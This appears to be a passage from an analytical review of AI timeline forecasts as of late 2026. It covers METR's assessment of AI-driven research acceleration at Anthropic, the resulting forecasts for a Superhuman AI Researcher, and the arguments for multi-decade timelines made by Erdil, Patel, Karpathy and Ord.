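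Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

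Anthropic's earlier public statements understated how much AI had sped up its research, although the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and a sceptic might suspect it of wanting to look fast. In a public report in August, it said that the speedup was considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, although Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. In the private version, Anthropic added that the speedup might plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

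METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### The November forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues released a new forecast that relied on it more than on any other source. They calculated that AI had made current progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. If the overall factor is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI's contribution is a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which is almost the same. Using the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 1.9 lowers AI's contribution to 1.32.

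A factor of 1.7 is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario the team judged in August to be too fast. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of their model's three-month-old forecasts, put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways.

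| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of runaway software progress | During 2027 |
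| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method gives two dates because one version accounts for uncertainty in the model's settings. The fourth method gives December if employees' reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips. The first and third methods don't account for AI speeding up research further, so their dates could be too late even if the trends they use are right.

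Several of the methods use the same few measurements from one company, so the rough agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusually fast, or METR overestimated it, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The last method has a further problem. It keeps the unusual runs in which the model reached 1.7 by November and discards the rest, which treats METR's guess as a reliable measurement. Suppose the true factor had a 4% chance of being that high. Suppose also that METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a result if it was, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. After the result, the chance that the factor is really that high is

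0.04 × 0.6 ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

The other 80% would consist of worlds with less acceleration and usually later dates. But Anthropic's own estimates agree in direction with METR's, so a forecaster could also conclude that the model's 4% was far too low. Lifland and colleagues considered both the model's settings and its structure as possible sources of the error, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Selecting different runs would not correct a mistake in the model's structure.

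The speedup's recent growth rate also matters. Lifland and colleagues tried keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. This gave later dates than matching the November figure alone, because the speedup was growing even faster in the typical run that matched only that figure.

A factor of 1 means that AI provides no help, so a forecaster can extend only the part above 1. That part would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in six months. Another six months at that rate would bring the factor to about 3.5 in May 2027. Extending the whole factor, from 1.2 to 1.7, would bring it to only 2.4. A small error in the May 2026 factor, which nobody measured precisely, can also change the forecast a great deal. If that factor was really 1.4, extending the part above 1 gives just 2.2.

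Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later, then earlier. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, his median for AGI was 2028. He later put even an Automated Coder in late 2029. In early 2026 he moved that forecast to mid-2028. That August he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November he and his co-authors all expected SAR during 2027, earlier than he had expected an Automated Coder that spring. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

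These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This assumption matters because Amodei publicly called for one in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

### Can software progress outrun chips and experiments?

Erdil doubts that software can improve much faster than the available computing power and experiments allow. Suppose a typical research project takes six days of thinking and coding and four days to run the experiment. Even if AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take four days instead of ten, so research would be only 2.5 times as fast. Better research taste could raise that limit by making some experiments unnecessary, but researchers would still have to test whether an idea that works in a small model also works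 in a large one.

METR's findings are some evidence against an early limit. Progress sped up even though training computation wasn't growing any faster. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of computation, data or new algorithms would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's computing power was also still growing, so the results don't show how fast software could improve if that growth stopped.

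*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, examines whether the feedback can sustain itself. That depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling in software quality doubles the amount of research it can do per year, and each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before (1.5 ÷ 2). If the first takes a year, infinitely many would take four years in total, although physical limits would stop the process after a finite number.

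If a chip shortage means that each doubling in software quality raises research capacity only 1.4-fold, the next doubling takes about 7% longer than the last (1.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.07), so progress slows. A fairly small disagreement about experiments can therefore lead one forecaster to expect runaway progress and another to expect a gradual slowdown.

AI could bring missing capacities forward without causing runaway progress. If it kept AI progress at 1.7 times the historical rate for five years, developers would make as much progress as they would otherwise make in 8.5 years. A capacity that needed that much progress would arrive three and a half years earlier, even if progress never sped up further.

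### How reliable are reports of faster work?

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

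METR (2026) had already objected to such a survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

People can even be wrong about whether AI saves them any time. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Outside experts were wrong too. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The trial used models from early 2025, so it casts doubt on people's self-assessments more than on the usefulness of current AI.

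The forecast of SAR in mid-2028 depends directly on employees' self-reports, but even reports that are far too high might not shift it by many years. If employees always exaggerate threefold, then when they report a 12-fold gain, the true gain is fourfold and needs another 1.6 doublings to reach 12-fold. At a hypothetical rate of one doubling every four months, that takes about six months. The error would be more serious if employees exaggerated more as their enthusiasm grew, because the estimated growth rate would also be wrong.

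The amount of code employees produce is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must therefore have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. As a rough illustration, if coding accounts for a third of research output in a standard production equation, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2.

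Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion. There is good reason to doubt the assumption about code, because Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity much more than it raised software releases. Some of Anthropic's extra code may therefore be worth little.

Naam found that OpenAI's agents improved only slowly at real tasks between June and October 2026, which is less dramatic than METR's assessment of Anthropic. Both findings can be true, because they come from different companies and Anthropic's index measures well-specified tasks, while Naam looked at work that employees wanted done. If the gap persists, Anthropic's index could keep rising quickly while AI became only slightly better at doing research without help.

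### Is research taste one capacity?

Suppose a researcher wants to give a language model lasting memory. She notices that her prototype retains facts but loses skills, and suspects that her test measures the wrong thing. She recalls a similar method that failed two years earlier, guesses that the model's size was the cause, and must decide whether to use a month's supply of chips on a larger trial. All of this counts as research taste, but it draws on perception, memory, prediction and judgement about what matters. An AI might predict experimental results very well but never suspect that the test measures the wrong thing.

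The AI Futures Model treats research taste as a quantity that AI can gradually increase. In the median run that matches METR's estimate, AI's taste in September 2026 equals that of a median human researcher. This is inferred from the model; nobody measured it by giving AI and human researchers the same open problems and comparing their choices. The closest evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents managed the engineering but did not produce results that the papers' authors would accept.

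This evidence doesn't rule out that AI has average research taste, because a median researcher's projects often fail too. It also doesn't show that AI can keep improving to the level of the best researchers. If taste is one ability, more training might improve every part of it together, and extending the trend to SAR would be reasonable. If taste is several abilities that arrive separately, SAR can't arrive until the last one does, as in the example with five capacities. People could supply the missing abilities until then, so AI could speed up research considerably before it replaced the researchers.

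Faster research also has to produce the missing capacities. METR measured acceleration on well-specified tasks, and AI probably helps most where it can quickly test whether a change worked. It can do that with scores on programming problems, but a full test of whether AI can learn a job over six months takes six months. A shorter task that predicts the result would avoid that wait, though inventing one itself requires research taste. Until researchers have such a task, AI could double the pace of progress on the index without bringing learning on the job much closer.

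## What is the case for timelines of decades today?

Many defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. Before ChatGPT, that was a "short" timeline, according to the policy researcher Helen Toner, whom Ord cites in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. A "long" timeline then meant there was no sign of AGI arriving within 30 years. Some defenders of long timelines base their estimates on trends in revenue and computing power. Others name an ability that AI lacks and estimate how long developers will need to add it.

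### Erdil's twenty years

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance of it within ten. He looked for an existing trend that leads to full automation within a few years and found none. No test measures how much remote work AI can do, and nobody knows how impressive a system must seem before it can do all remote work. He considered revenue the most reliable guide and used that of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry and publishes its accounts every quarter.

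Erdil first estimated how much revenue full automation would bring. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home, and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the worldwide figure would be roughly $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years.

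He chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent for a slowdown is internet companies, whose revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since. The table shows how much the assumption matters in a simplified case where revenue must double seven times and the first doubling takes a year.

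| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (straight-line growth) | 127 |

Erdil wrote that allowing for any slowdown would lead to timelines of several decades. That is too strong, since a 10% fall adds only three years in this example. His median depends heavily on how quickly he expects a booming industry to slow down, and he doesn't mention missing capacities in this part of the argument.

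They are part of his second calculation, which concerns computing power. Because of Moravec's paradox, he expects AI to have the smallest advantage at the abilities evolution refined longest. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. To learn something, AI also needs more examples than a person does. Erdil therefore expects that automating remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the workers' brains perform.

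Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, so all human brains together perform about 10^25. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10^21, equivalent to four million brains. If prices keep falling at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the capacity of all human brains in 20 years. Companies don't need to match every brain, though. Erdil accepts that they might use scarce chips to replace the most productive workers first, but he replied that AI was earning only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to the world's average output per person, and that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared.

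Both calculations estimate when AI will actually be doing the world's remote work. A model might be able to do every remote job several years before there are enough chips to run all the copies needed. So Erdil's date isn't directly comparable with a forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, although he thought a researcher's job was too messy to be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

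Erdil's timelines have since shortened. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation and gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. If "full automation" now includes physical work, his forecast has moved by more than the five years from 2045 to 2040.

Recent revenue would justify a change of about this size. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion by July 2026, after more than tripling in about seven months. If the next doubling takes four months and growth then slows by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumed for Nvidia, revenue would reach $20 trillion in about 11 years, in late 2037.

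### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel based his argument on his attempts to use AI at work, which he described in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and saw no way to help them improve. His human editors get better because they notice what the audience likes and remember it. A model may pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

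Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. No amount of notes would teach a student to play. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in 2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, no matter how much more data companies collected about those jobs.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why developers can't simply leave training switched on. A neural network stores each piece of knowledge across many numerical weights, so changing the weights to add something new can destroy older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the brain, a separate structure called the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

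Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He chose the date by a loose comparison with past progress. The first GPT model was seven years old in 2025, so another seven years seemed long enough for someone to find a way for AI to learn like this. Similarly, he thought AI's use of ordinary computer programs was at the stage its use of language had reached with GPT-2, four years before GPT-4.

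Patel's forecast allows for decades only if AGI hasn't arrived by those dates. Developers have been increasing training computation more than fourfold a year, but they can't continue beyond about 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. Patel expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after that, which would leave the world fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel disagreed about little except learning on the job. He expected AI to be able to do this by the end of 2028 because automated research would make that happen sooner. Greenblatt replied that he thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can also do. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but it is improving at both.

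Greenblatt also argued that AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and developers would soon be using 10^27 to train one model, about 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If AI learned as much from each operation as people do, that model would be far more capable than any human. An AI could therefore learn much less efficiently than people and still replace researchers.

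Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei said more cautiously that there was some evidence it was easier than it seemed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) inferred that a solution was not close, because AI companies were paying a whole supply chain of other firms to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. That spending would be wasteful if a model that could learn such skills on the job were nearly ready. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because a company might pay for those skills to sell a better product in the meantime.

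Douglas's prediction looks likely to fail. In late November 2026, Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He had pointed out this gap 17 months earlier.

### Nines, robots and long chains of reasoning

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, argues that each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% success to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. An impressive demonstration may therefore come years before a dependable product. In October 2025 he thought AGI was another decade away, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*

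METR's time horizons give a rough estimate of how long each extra nine of reliability might take. On its S-shaped curve with β equal to 1, an AI that succeeds at 90% of tasks of some length needs a horizon 11 times as long to succeed at 99% of them. If the horizon doubles every four months, that increase takes 14 months, and getting from 90% to 99.999% takes about four and a half years. With the flatter curve measured for Claude Opus 4.5, getting to 99.999% takes nearly eight years. The argument can therefore justify most of a decade for work like driving, where mistakes kill people, but much less for work that colleagues routinely check.

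At the time, Karpathy also called AI agents "slop". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts that two months later he described them as "alien tools" that were shaking his profession. His reversal shows how quickly agents became useful to programmers. It is weaker evidence about the nines, since a programmer can benefit greatly from an agent that still makes mistakes.

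Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world. He argues that AI must learn to predict what its actions will do, and that predicting text won't teach it this. His argument is about which method will work, so getting a date from it requires guessing how soon a better method will arrive. Douglas had expected robots to start working much faster in 2026 than people thought. Yet Erdil predicts that in 2027 robots will do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, which suggests that they were still far behind people at physical work at the end of 2026.

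Another argument from early 2025 divides intelligence into quick recognition, which neural networks already do well, and sustained reasoning, which requires repeatedly judging whether the last step was any good. On this view, reasoning gets exponentially harder as it gets longer, and extrapolating the previous year's progress implied a wait of about 15 years.

Long mathematical proofs were an obvious test of the argument, and AI has done far better on them than the argument implied. Besides OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But AI can use a proof checker to test whether a step is valid. The argument may still hold for work in which AI has to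 judge its steps alone.

### Does adoption take decades?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades because organisations change slowly. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

This argument is about when people will use AI, while milestones such as HLMI are about what AI can do. If AI can do all of an accountant's work by 2032 but firms take another 25 years to hand it over, a forecast of 2032 for the capability would still be correct. Adoption matters more for milestones defined by effects on the world, such as Ord's, and for Erdil's revenue threshold. It matters least for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because the company that builds one is also its first user.

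Patel doesn't think slow adoption explains much so far. He wrote in 2025 that large companies had yet to transform their work because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, rather than because managers are too conservative. His own experience is a small piece of evidence for this, since he was eager to automate his editing and still had to hire people. If he is right, companies could adopt AI quickly once it learns on the job, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide to the delay.

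### Who has changed their mind?

Forecasts have moved in both directions since 2024. 80,000 Hours explains that people were excited about reasoning models because they hoped training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work. Timelines grew longer during 2025 as that hope faded, then shortened again, most sharply in November 2026.

Patel's change of view is the most informative, because he had publicised the strongest argument for long timelines based on an ability AI lacks. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Progress in mathematics influenced him most, but he also cites METR's assessment of Anthropic and the growing use of AI inside OpenAI, where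 the heaviest users among its researchers went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents to over $7,000 in one summer.

He argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want new concepts, and a proof is often valuable because it leads to one. An AI company's main goal is a recipe that trains a better model, and it can measure whether a recipe works. A model that tries thousands of new combinations of known ideas could therefore be very useful without any deep insight.

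Patel now thinks AI can do most AI research without learning on the job, and that automated research would then produce that ability. He hasn't decided that learning on the job is easy. A reader objected that somebody still has to define a good measure of progress, which is much of the difficulty in building AGI. Patel suggested measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That would test learning in an unfamiliar setting, but a game lasts hours and gives a score, whereas his video editor would have to learn from months of vague comments.

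Others have moved less far or started from earlier dates. A researcher writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* almost doubled his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, partly because of progress on huge programming tasks that a computer can check. By mid-November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. Häggström (2026) writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano's interview with Patel contributed to his own recent shift towards expecting enormous changes within months.

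These changes of mind aren't independent. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's report about one company, and Christiano partly persuaded Häggström.

Not everyone has moved to shorter timelines. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises economists' evidence that each further unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last. Even great success in mathematics could come years before AI can do most other work. According to *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, it is plausible that AI will be vastly superhuman at formal subjects for several years around 2030 while remaining worse than people at most white-collar jobs.

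### Do gaps close soon after people name them?

People who expect AI soon often reply that sceptics keep naming gaps that then close. Patel gives the example of an interview two years before his November essay, in which he asked Amodei why models that know so much don't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. By October 2026 OpenAI was publishing hundreds of new mathematical results. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index also rose quickly within months of the tests' release.

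Sceptics reply that when AI closes one gap in its abilities, another becomes visible. Ord points out that although AI can now prove theorems, there is very little evidence it can "ask powerful questions" or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Both are right, because AI can achieve a result like this without doing everything mathematicians do.

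The date depends on how many gaps remain as well as how fast each one closes. If each gap takes 18 months to close and then reveals the next, three more gaps would take four and a half years and 12 more would take 18 years. Developers can work on several known gaps at once, but not on those that nobody has noticed yet.

It helps to ask whether a sceptic named the gap and a test for it before the results came in. Patel did this for learning on the job. His test was whether an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a person would, and AI still can't do that. The gaps that closed fastest were mostly in abilities that could be scored automatically, so developers could train on them directly. Their fast closing is good evidence against adding decades for every weakness in current AI, but weaker evidence about an ability that takes six months to test.

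### Ord's broad timelines

Ord thinks most people shouldn't choose between the early and late camps. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He argues that anyone who gives a narrow range must be nearly certain that equally well-informed people are wrong, although in such disagreements the other person is right about half the time. Most of the leading forecasters also have broad distributions. Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would give a fairly good forecast.

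One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* has a median that is decades away after he talks to certain sceptics and less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo. Averaging their views would at least stop his forecast from depending on whom he talked to most recently.

The same method works on the November figures. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%, so an equal mixture gives at least 35%. Equal weights are hard to justify if one side has forecast much better than the other. But AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI early predicted benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it late, which gives Ord some support.

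A government can't justify planning around whichever date it finds convenient when the uncertainty is this wide. Ord compares a government that does so to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they may not agree until AI is already transforming the world. He wants governments and universities to prepare more for an early arrival, when people will be least ready.

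He worries that specialists in AI safety may be making the opposite mistake and neglecting work that takes longer to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students. Plans for a late arrival should also rely less on present conditions, because by 2035 the leading companies and governments may be different and public feeling about AI may be much stronger.

Ord's example is a book that needs five years to have much effect. When he wrote the essay, earlier in 2026, he put the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book kept roughly 80% of its expected value. He adds that work done now may also be worth more because fewer people are doing it. His advice depends on the probability. Someone who puts the chance at 35% should still prefer the book to a quick project worth half the book's full value, because the book keeps 65% of that value, but at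 60% the book keeps only 40% and the quick project is better.
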